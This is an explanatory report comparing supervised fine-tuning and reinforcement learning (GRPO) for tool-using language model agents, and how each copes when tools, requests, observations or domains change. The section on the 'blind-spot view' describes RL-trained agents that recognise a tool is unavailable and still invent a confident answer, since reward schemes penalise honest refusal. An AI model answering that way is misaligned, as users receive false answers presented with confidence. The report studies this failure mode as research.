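# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for tool-using language model agents: how each fails when the environment changes

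## How tool-using agents are trained and what can change around them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. By itself, such a model cannot look up this morning's train times or send an email, and it has only the information in its training data. Developers get around these limits by connecting the model to tools. A tool is software, such as a search engine, calculator, customer database or booking system, that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. In this report, an agent is a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it gives an answer.

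In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sort the ways of getting a model to use tools into three groups. A developer can leave the model as it is and explain the tools in the prompt, train it on recorded examples of tool use (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning, or RL). SFT and RL both change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Both usually start from a base model, one that already follows instructions. Either method can greatly raise a model's score on the tools it trained with. How much of that gain remains when the tools change depends partly on what each method exposes the model to during training.

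### The agent loop

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simulated directory of places in Beijing. In one example, a user gives the phone number 00001433 and asks where the place is. None of the agent's twelve tools can find a location directly from a phone number, so the agent first calls `caller_id_lookup` with the number, which returns the name of the place. It then calls `search_map_coordinates` with that name and answers with the longitude and latitude it gets back.

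An observation is what a tool returns. The trajectory is the full record of the task: the request, each tool call, each observation and the final answer. The interface consists of the tools' names, their descriptions and the format in which the agent must write a call. Many developers now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for interfaces in which a tool definition includes a unique name, a description of what the tool does and a schema of the parameters it expects. The software around the model adds these definitions to the text the model receives with the request.

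An agent gets information about a tool from the description in its current prompt and from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. As long as nothing changes, the two sources agree, and a test cannot show which one the agent relies on. A developer who renames or rewrites a tool changes the description but not the weights.

Some notation makes the training methods easier to compare. Let $q$ be the request, $a_t$ the agent's action at step $t$ (a tool call or the final answer, with any reasoning that the model writes before it) and $o_t$ the observation that follows. Before step $t$ the agent has the history

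$$h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the function by which the model, with weights $\theta$, gives each possible next action $a_t$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ based on the history $h_t$. After the agent acts, the environment (the tools and the data behind them) returns an observation $o_t$. The software adds the action and observation to the history, and the loop repeats until the agent answers or reaches a step limit, which varies by task. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) set the limit during training at 5 turns for answering questions with a search engine and 30 for household tasks in a text game.

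### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs trajectories to copy. People can record them, or a stronger model can write them. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to each recorded action, given the history that preceded it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as a sum over all $N$ recorded steps, which in the notation above is

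$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The minus sign and the logarithm turn a low probability into a high penalty. If the model gives the recorded call a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The model writes token by token, so the log-probability of a call is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The training signal therefore reaches every part of a string such as `caller_id_lookup`, including the parts that are only convention.

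The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded action, so a different chain of tools that would lead to the same coordinates gets no more credit than a nonsensical one. The histories also come from the recordings. When the model trains on the second step of the phone-number task, its history always contains the correct first step and the correct name returned. It never has to continue from its own wrong first step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent does not act in the environment during training, so it never observes what its own actions lead to. In their example, an agent that learns to book flights from recordings of successful bookings has no experience of the error message that follows an invalid date, and it may well enter an invalid date.

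The recordings also omit whatever their makers did not anticipate or encounter. Lv and colleagues point out that every history in the usual datasets comes from a successful run, which leaves out error states, ambiguous feedback and variant names for the same tool. The histories that the agent meets in use therefore differ from those it trained on, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. This gap comes more from the recordings than from the loss function, which allows training on a trajectory in which a call fails and the next one repairs the damage, provided that somebody has recorded it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that more recordings alone will be enough. They report that synthetic recordings widen the coverage but bring only incremental gains, since the examples remain static.

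SFT is nonetheless more common for language agents because it gives the model a signal at every token and does not require a way to score attempts. Many websites provide no such score. For example, a form may appear to go through without any indication of whether each field was filled in correctly.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In RL the model produces the trajectories itself. It attempts a task, calling real or simulated tools, and a program scores the result with a reward $R(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the trajectory. Training looks for the weights that make the expected reward as large as possible:

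$$\max_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right].$$

The subscript $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ matters most for the comparison with SFT, since it means that the average runs over the model's own attempts, mistakes included. Xi and colleagues give the direction in which each update moves the weights, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

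This formula uses the log-probability of an action given its history, as SFT does. If the trajectories came from a file of recordings and every reward were 1, the formula would give the SFT update, up to a scaling factor. RL thus differs from SFT in where the trajectories come from and how much weight each one gets.

In its plain form the method is unstable, because the reward of a single attempt depends heavily on chance and on how hard the task happens to be. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the research on agents discussed here, deals with this by comparing attempts at the same task. The model attempts a task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. Its advantage, $A_i$, is how far that reward lies above or below the average reward of all $G$ attempts, $\bar r$, in units of their standard deviation, $s$:

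$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Xi and colleagues used groups of 8 attempts per task, and DeepSeek-AI (2025) used groups of 16 to train its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*.

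The reward that Lv and colleagues used makes a convenient worked case. It is 0.8 × correct + 0.2 × well-formed, where each term is here taken as 1 or 0. Suppose that the agent makes eight attempts at the phone-number task, all of them well-formed, and gives the right coordinates in two. The two correct attempts earn 1.0 each and the other six earn 0.2. The mean is (2 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.36 for a correct attempt and 0.04 for a wrong one, so the variance is (2 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.04) / 8 = 0.12 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.6 / 0.35, or about +1.73 before rounding, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. (The division by eight follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by seven instead, which shrinks the advantages slightly.)

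The advantages sum to zero, and their size depends on how rare success is within the group:

| Correct attempts out of 8 (all well-formed) | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The split between 0.8 and 0.2 does not affect these figures. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would give the same advantages, because the formula cancels any shift or rescaling. The format term matters only when attempts differ in format. If one of the six wrong attempts were also malformed, it would receive a reward of 0 and its advantage would fall to about −1.02, while the advantage of each of the other five would be about −0.48.

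If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the numerator of the advantage and the standard deviation are both zero, so the advantage is zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard software sets the advantage to 0 in this case, so the group provides no training signal from the reward. This is common. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters (the count of a model's weights) to call tools. They found that up to 80% of the tasks gave no signal, and that a task the model solved in every attempt usually stayed solved in later rounds. In an environment that never changes, the reward therefore provides less and less signal as training continues. Once an agent succeeds every time, the reward does not train it further to, for example, read the tool descriptions more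 closely.

The full GRPO objective adds two brakes to the advantage. With $y_i$ for everything the model writes in attempt $i$, and $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid q)$ for the ratio between its probability under the updated policy and under the policy that produced it, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

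Clipping limits how much an update can improve the objective by changing the ratio. With ε = 0.2, for instance, making a successful attempt more than 20% more likely than before brings no further gain. The last term penalises the distance between the policy's probability distribution and that of a reference copy of the model. Some versions omit this term, and many apply the ratio to each token separately.

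Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent looks up the name correctly and then misreads the coordinates, training makes both the correct lookup and the misreading less likely. Training also makes a pointless extra call more likely if the attempt succeeds. These errors partly average out over many attempts, but Hu and colleagues still list assigning credit in long chains of calls among the field's unsolved problems.

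Developers often combine SFT and RL. DeepSeek-AI trained its model on a few thousand example conversations, then applied RL, then a second round of SFT that included selected outputs from the model, and then RL again.

### Four kinds of change

Public tools change often enough to matter in practice. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools under the protocol. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1% by the latest versions. The researchers also tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. These figures cover public servers, and a company's internal tools may well be more stable. Many of the changes were also mild, since rewritten descriptions and newly added tools were the most common kinds among the published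 packages. The protocol lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, but the notice goes to the software around the model and does not change the model's weights.

Lv and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change by which part of the loop differs from training, and their sandbox experiment tests each kind separately. Buying a train ticket can illustrate most of them.

The wording of a request can change. An agent trained on sentences like "Find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai on 12 May" may receive "I'm supposed to be in Shanghai before lunch on Wednesday, any ideas?", or the same question buried in a long message about a meeting. The task and the tools are the same, but the agent has to work out what the user wants from unfamiliar phrasing.

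A change in the tools can be superficial or deep. The railway may rename its `get-tickets` tool and alter nothing else. It may keep the name but change what the tool does, so that the price no longer includes the reservation fee. Or it may change the steps, merging two tools into one or requiring a station code before the search when the agent used to fetch it afterwards. An agent that reads the current descriptions can in principle handle each of these changes before its first call. The difficulty is distinguishing a change in name from a change in how the tools work.

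The third kind of change is in what the tools return, so it appears only after a call. The ticket search may return an error, an empty list, a table in an unfamiliar layout, or a message that the service has moved and the agent should use another tool. Some of these results require a different next step, while others mean the task is over, for instance when the only booking system is down. A model that sorts photographs doesn't have to choose between continuing and stopping, because it only labels each picture.

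Finally, the whole domain can change. For example, an agent that learned to buy train tickets might now have to book a hospital appointment. The requests, tools and returned data are all new, but the procedure (search, select, confirm) is the same. The agent can succeed only if it learned that procedure in a form that does not depend on stations and fares.

In practice, the four kinds of change overlap. For example, an agent that calls a renamed tool by its old name gets an error, so a change in the tools also changes what they return. Experimenters test each kind separately because an agent can cope with one and fail at another, and an overall score would hide the difference.

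### How an early error spreads

Each of an agent's actions and observations enters the history, $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$, and the policy conditions every later action on that whole history. A mistake at one step can therefore affect later steps, unlike in an ordinary classification task, where a mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next.

Suppose the first lookup in the phone-number task returns nothing, and the agent continues with a made-up name. The second tool works correctly and returns the coordinates of whatever place has that name, or nothing again. The agent may then report the wrong location in the right format. The rest of the trajectory is wrong, although only the first step encountered a changed environment. Misreading the request can cause similar errors one step earlier by starting the agent on an unsuitable chain of tools.

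An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95 and never recovers from an error completes a two-step task 90% of the time and a six-step task 74% of the time. Real agents can do worse, because a history that contains an error is unlike anything in the training data, which makes a second error more likely. They can also do better, because the history contains evidence of the error that they can use to recover.

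Even when the tools stay the same, small differences grow along a trajectory. Liu, Qian and colleagues ran five open models on a standard tool-calling test ten times each, changing only the random seed. Scores hardly moved on single-turn tasks but deviated by up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks. The format in which the software wrote the earlier conversation into the prompt had a larger effect, with scores differing by about 6 to 8% between two formats containing the same information. A gap of two or three points between two training methods on multi-turn tasks is therefore weak evidence by itself that one method is better.

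An agent's ability to recover from errors depends on whether it has learned to act on histories that contain them. SFT on clean recordings provides no such histories. During RL, the agent produces them by making mistakes in the training environment, but if the tools' names and rules stay the same throughout training, it still gets no practice with changed tools.

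## Three views on what makes an agent robust

Researchers disagree about how much practice with its own mistakes helps an agent once the tools change. Those who hold the method view think this practice matters most, because RL teaches an agent the rule behind a task while SFT teaches it the examples. Those who hold the blind-spot view think both methods leave an agent with weaknesses, but different ones. Those who hold the data view think the tasks and environments used in training matter at least as much as the method.

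### The method view: RL learns the rule, SFT memorises the examples

This view's slogan comes from an experiment that did not involve tools. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an open 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then changed a rule in each.

One task is a card game in which the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them, so the model has to calculate with card values it did not see in training. For example, a hand with an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king can be solved under the training rule with 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. Under the test rule, the king counts as 13, so that equation is illegal,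 but (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 works. Every prompt includes the current rule, so the model has all the information it needs.

In the other task, navigation, the model follows written directions through city streets, past named landmarks. It turns by compass direction ("north", "northeast") in training, but has to use relative directions ("left", "slightly right") in the test. Both tasks come in a text version and a version with images.

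All the models started from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT. One copy then got more SFT and another got RL, with equal computation. The RL algorithm was PPO, an older relative of GRPO. A program checked each answer and reported errors, and the model could try again, up to five times in the card game and twice at each step in navigation. A correct equation scored 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong total scored −1, an equation with numbers not in the hand scored −2, and any other illegal answer scored −3. In navigation, a correct step scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1.

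| Test with the changed rule | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text (hands solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images (hands solved) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is the strongest result in the table. The starting model could already use relative directions, and further SFT on compass directions almost completely destroyed that ability. RL's gains in the card game are much less impressive, at three or four points, and the model still fails on about 85% of hands. In navigation with images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the changed rule, because a single wrong step makes the whole route a failure.

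RL also did better than SFT when the appearance of the task changed. When the model trained only on black suits, RL raised the share of red hands it solved from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When the model trained on routes in New York and was tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world, RL raised the number it completed from 3 (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%), while SFT lowered it to 2 (11.1%), a loss of only one route.

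Chu and colleagues found that RL in the text card game worked only after a first round of SFT. When they applied RL directly to the original model, every run failed to improve. The model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checking program could not extract an answer, so there was no useful reward to learn from. SFT fixed the output format. But after too much SFT, RL could not rescue a navigation model whose accuracy under the changed rule had already dropped below 1%. In the text card game, RL improved accuracy under the changed rule by only 0.48 points with one try per hand, compared with 5.99 points with ten tries. Much of the benefit thus seems to depend on practice in revising an answer after an error message.

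### Why copying can leave an agent lost

An explanation for such a gap existed long before language models could use tools. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn by copying an expert, for instance to steer a car in a racing game. Suppose that the copier $\hat\pi$ chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert $\pi^*$ gets into, and that the task has $T$ steps. If $J$ is the expected total cost and no step costs more than 1, then

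$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen. The other appears because a mistake can take the agent into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it may get every remaining step wrong. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, an agent that gets every step wrong after its first mistake averages about 0.5 mistakes in a 10-step task and about 4.2 in a 30-step task. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.3.

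Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner then trains on all the situations collected so far. The extra loss now grows as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can repair the damage within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake can't be repaired, as is roughly the case when an agent emails the wrong customer, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

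The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and newer theory is kinder to copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, training on $n$ recorded trajectories gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

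The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the copier's trajectories differ from the expert's, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training chooses among. The task length $T$ does not appear in the bound, although longer tasks may need a larger set of policies. So with enough recordings, copying need not get worse as tasks get longer. But the guarantee applies only when the copier and the expert act in the same environment, so it does not cover cases where a renamed tool or a new error message takes the agent off the recorded path at the first step.

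Language model agents do drift in practice. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied two coding agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained by SFT on trajectories from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each agent and the stronger model 50 times on ten software bugs, converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and measured the distance between each agent's distribution and the stronger model's. The distance dipped slightly in the first ten turns, rose sharply until turn 30, then rose more slowly. Random subsets of the stronger model's runs stayed close to each other throughout. The theory of compounding errors predicts this pattern, although a history that differs from the stronger model's is not necessarily worse.

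This explanation supports training on an agent's own histories, which is narrower than supporting RL. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, separate the two by asking who produces the history and who supplies the action to learn:

| Method | Who produces the histories | Who supplies the actions to learn | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The expert | The expert | Equal |
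| RL | The agent | The agent | Its advantage |
| DAgger | The agent and the expert, by turns | The expert | Equal |

Their version of DAgger needs no reward, yet it beat the other training methods they tried, which included SFT and GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, a DAgger-trained agent with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3%, 3.9 points above the best alternative, and one with 8 billion solved 29.8%, 3.6 points above. The comparison with GRPO is rough because GRPO trained on 293 selected tasks, while DAgger had 2,338 available.

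### Why RL may preserve more of the base model

The other explanation for RL's advantage concerns how far training moves a model from where it began. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when they are identical and grows as $p$ favours outputs that $q$ makes unlikely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that among all the ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find the one closest to the base model.

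Suppose a base model solves a task by chain A with probability 0.6 and by an equally correct chain B with probability 0.1, and fails with probability 0.3. Discarding the failures and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.86 and B 0.14. The divergence of this new distribution from the base model is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no distribution with perfect accuracy comes closer. Now suppose the recordings for SFT happen to use only chain B. Training pulls the model towards always using B, a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Both models would solve the task every time, but SFT would move its model much further from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under some simplifying assumptions about the set of possible policies, policy-gradient RL ends at the closest perfect policy.

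To test the idea, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. They then tested the trained models on six general benchmarks unrelated to the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. In tool use, the decline with SFT was modest at first and became steep as the model approached its highest accuracy on the new task. The RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model.

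A further comparison, on the science questions, isolated the cause. Models forgot less when they trained on their own answers than when they trained on answers from outside, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. SFT could do better than RL, however, when the researchers chose its examples well. In a toy task with images of digits, where many labelings were equally correct, SFT on the labels closest to the base model preserved more than RL did.

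Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. SFT improved Llama 3.1 8B by 25.2 points on instruction following but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 27.8 points. GRPO improved it by 18.4 points, with a loss of only 3.4 on other tasks. On an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO produced a gain of 60.4 points and no loss, while SFT produced a gain of 25.5 and a loss of 36.4. Removing GRPO's penalty for distance from the reference model made little difference in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's group comparison produced smaller gains but also little forgetting. The remaining possible explanation was that GRPO trains on the model's own current output, and they tested this by changing SFT. When the model wrote fresh examples at the start of every pass through the data, SFT reached at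 least comparable accuracy on the new task with mild forgetting or none, but examples written once by the initial model were not enough to achieve this.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, explaining 96% of the variation in the digit task and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found that this relation did not always hold in their own experiments, and they emphasise the direction of the divergence instead. SFT minimises a divergence averaged over the target's outputs, while RL minimises one averaged over the model's own outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now presents this account. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the RL direction preserved old knowledge better only when the model's distribution began with separate peaks for old and new tasks. With a single peak, it preserved slightly less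 than the SFT direction. They consider several peaks more realistic for a language model.

Training on an agent's own attempts can also do harm. Lauffer and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter coding agent begin each task and a stronger model take over partway. SFT on the stronger model's steps and ordinary recordings raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.2% to 40.0%. When the training also included the agent's own steps, the score was only 31.8%, even though every trajectory had succeeded. A trajectory can pass the final tests despite many useless steps, and SFT reinforces those steps too.

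None of the forgetting experiments changed a tool between training and testing. They support the method view only if the base model can already read unfamiliar tool descriptions and SFT can erase that ability. The navigation result of Chu and colleagues makes this plausible, because their starting model had the ability and lost it.

### The blind-spot view: SFT ignores feedback, RL insists on finishing

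Lv and colleagues trained the same model with both SFT and RL on the simulated directory of places in Beijing. They agree that RL copes better with many changes, but deny that this makes it robust. They argue that each method fails in a characteristic way because of what it rewards or leaves out.

Clean recordings contain no failed calls, so an SFT agent can learn the sequence of calls without learning to change it in response to an observation. Lv and colleagues compare the result to an open-loop controller, which carries out a fixed programme without measuring its effects. If a tool returns "use the other tool instead", such an agent may carry on as though the call had succeeded. Because it has memorised surface patterns, it would also choose a tool by its familiar name even when the current description forbids it.

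RL penalises an agent that ignores an error whenever doing so leads to a wrong answer, which gives the agent a reason to read both tool descriptions and feedback. Its weakness appears when no correct answer exists, because the usual reward assumes that every task has a solution. As long as every training task has an answer, a refusal can never score above a wrong guess. Suppose that GRPO samples eight well-formed attempts at a hard task, of which one is a lucky correct guess, six are wrong, and one honestly reports that it could not find the answer. The refusal receives the same reward as a wrong answer, 0.2, and therefore the same advantage, −0.38, while the correct guess has an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes the guess more likely and the refusal less likely.

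Lv and colleagues conclude that an RL agent can recognise a fatal error and still invent an answer. Part of their evidence is transcripts in which the RL agent remarks that a tool seems to be unavailable and then answers anyway, while the SFT agent does not mention the error. The RL agent's failure would be more worrying for safety, because the user sees a confident answer from a system that had evidence against it. Their causal explanation remains a hypothesis, as they acknowledge. Clean recordings for SFT also contain no refusals, so either method could produce a habit of always answering.

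### The data view: what the agent trains on matters more

Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, give developers reasons to worry about the training examples first, whereas a developer who accepts the method view would choose RL and worry less about the examples. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public collections of tool calls. On tests from a collection the model had not trained on, RL's average lead over SFT was less than one point. Changing the training collection could matter far more. On the same unfamiliar test, SFT models averaged 75.3% after training on one collection and 64.8% after training on another, compared with 73.7% with no training.

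In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train agents in one environment and tested them in others. Success in the unfamiliar environments usually fell. For example, training on a box-pushing puzzle cut an agent's success in a simulated online shop from 34.4% to 15.0%. The size of the loss varied with the training environment, and agents tended to lose less when that environment had more information to process and required longer plans. They also observe that much of the evidence for RL's generalisation comes from new variants of a familiar task, rather than tasks with substantially different tools, states and goals. The card game with a new value for the king is one such variant.

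The two experiments undermine the expectation that choosing RL will by itself make an agent robust, but neither directly refutes the method view. Laskar and colleagues score whether a model writes the expected calls without running the tools, so an agent cannot react to an error or drift off course. Liu, Guan and colleagues compare RL environments with one another and do not compare RL with SFT on the same task.

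### The questions that divide them

Renaming tools can help test whether an agent has learned their names or their meanings. On the method view, renaming a tool will hurt an SFT agent more than an RL agent. On the data view, an agent trained either way should cope if tool names varied during training, and may fail if they never did. A plain rename is not enough to settle the question, because an agent might recognise a new name that is similar to the old one. Random names, or a familiar name attached to a new function, make a harder test.

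An agent can read tool descriptions carefully before its first call and still ignore what the tool returns, so whether agents heed feedback is a separate question. The blind-spot view's sharpest prediction is that when a tool returns an explicit instruction to do something else, the RL agent will follow it and the SFT agent will not. If both fail, or if SFT agents succeed after seeing a few recorded recoveries, the problem is due more to what the recordings contain than to the loss function.

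The dispute over forced completion is about its cause. If outcome rewards produce it, RL should make an agent refuse less often than its base model did, and adding impossible tasks to training and rewarding refusal on them should reverse the effect. If the cause is instead that all the training tasks were solvable, SFT on solvable tasks should also produce forced completion.

It is also unclear how far RL's lead extends. An agent may handle a changed rule in a familiar game but still perform worse in an environment where the tools, goals and observations are all new. The lead may also shrink when both methods get the same data and careful tuning. Laskar and colleagues, for instance, did their SFT with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, whereas Chu and colleagues updated the whole model. Even with equal data, the two methods can use different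 amounts of computation, because RL has to generate its attempts as well as learn from them.

The most important practical question is whether better data can make SFT robust. Chu and colleagues added recordings that included errors and the checker's messages, found that accuracy under the changed card rule still fell, and concluded that SFT inherently leads to memorising. However, their added examples varied the mistakes but kept the king's value the same. Lv and colleagues concluded the opposite after training on recordings with altered tool names, unexpected observations and fatal errors. The two results are compatible if SFT needs examples of the kind of change the agent will face. In that case, developers have to anticipate the change before training.

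## The experiment that trained one model both ways and then changed its tools

Comparing the three views requires training one model on the same tasks by both methods, then testing both versions under the same changes. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, which Lv and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to this. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,050 tasks, one by SFT and the other by GRPO. They then tested both on 880 other tasks, first in the original setting and then with one kind of change at a time.

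### A directory with scrambled names

Each entry in the Beijing directory has a name, a phone number, coordinates, a district and a category. Lv and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, such as `exotlwnk`, and every phone number with an invented one, such as 00000001. A language model may have read about many of Beijing's hotels and museums, so it could sometimes answer from memory if it saw their real names. The random names mean it has to call a tool. The test tasks also use a separate set of places, so remembering answers from training doesn't help. The coordinates and districts are still real, however, so an agent that knows some of Beijing's geography could guess a place's district from its coordinates.

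Twelve tools search the directory. Three form a one-way circle, finding coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number. Six more find the district or the category from a name, a pair of coordinates or a phone number. The last three calculate the distance between two pairs of coordinates, a discounted adult ticket price and a discounted child ticket price. To find the distance between two places from their phone numbers, an agent must therefore make five calls: two to find the names, two to find the coordinates and one to calculate the distance.

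For each task, the researchers picked the starting information and the answer, worked out the chain of tools between them, and then had a language model turn the chain into a question and answer in ordinary language. The chains have one to six steps. About 28% have two, and nearly 40% have three or more. A program can check every final answer exactly, so the reward for RL is reliable.

### How the two agents trained

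For SFT, Lv and colleagues updated all of the model's weights for 800 steps on clean recordings. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 0.00003. For RL, they ran GRPO for 280 steps with eight attempts per task and a learning rate of 0.000001. The tools ran as a working service during RL, so the agent received an error code when a call failed. The researchers left out any advice on what to do next, to keep the comparison with SFT fair.

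The researchers aimed for comparable amounts of computation and trained both agents until accuracy levelled off in the original setting. The step counts are little help in checking whether the computation was comparable, because each RL step includes generating and scoring many attempts. They give the SFT batch size, the number of examples per update, as 2. If that is the total, 800 steps covered only 1,600 examples, about a quarter of those available. If several processors each handled two examples at a time, the SFT agent was trained on more.

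### Accuracy and retention

Retention is accuracy after a change as a percentage of the same agent's accuracy in the original setting:

$$\text{retention} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy in the original setting}}.$$

For a small change in the call format, Lv and colleagues list both the accuracy after the change and the retention. Dividing the first by the second gives the accuracy in the original setting:

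$$\text{base: } \frac{31.82}{1.0853} \approx 29.3\% \qquad \text{SFT: } \frac{81.59}{0.9917} \approx 82.3\% \qquad \text{RL: } \frac{92.39}{1.0113} \approx 91.4\%$$

The same division works for the copies of each agent that the researchers saved during training:

| Agent | Correct answers out of 880 | Accuracy in the original setting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 258 | 29.3% |
| SFT, step 200 | 577 | 65.6% |
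| SFT, step 400 | 711 | 80.8% |
| SFT, step 600 | 718 | 81.6% |
| SFT, step 800 | 724 | 82.3% |
| RL, step 40 | 475 | 54.0% |
| RL, step 80 | 648 | 73.6% |
| RL, step 160 | 720 | 81.8% |
| RL, step 240 | 805 | 91.5% |
| RL, step 280 | 804 | 91.4% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the format change itself. In one place a keyword changes from `arguments` to `args`, and in another from `args` to `arguments`. The division gives the same result either way.)

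The finished RL agent was originally nine points more accurate than the finished SFT agent, so it can still score higher after a change that hurts both equally. In one test, the coordinate search returned nothing and the agent had to find another way. The RL agent then answered 68.3% of all tasks correctly and the SFT agent 62.2%, but retention was almost the same, at 74.8% for RL and 75.6% for SFT. The RL agent from step 160 had nearly the same original accuracy as the finished SFT agent, but scored 55.3% on this test, seven points below it. A half-trained agent is an imperfect substitute for a finished one, but the finished RL agent's six-point lead here seems to come mostly from its higher original accuracy.

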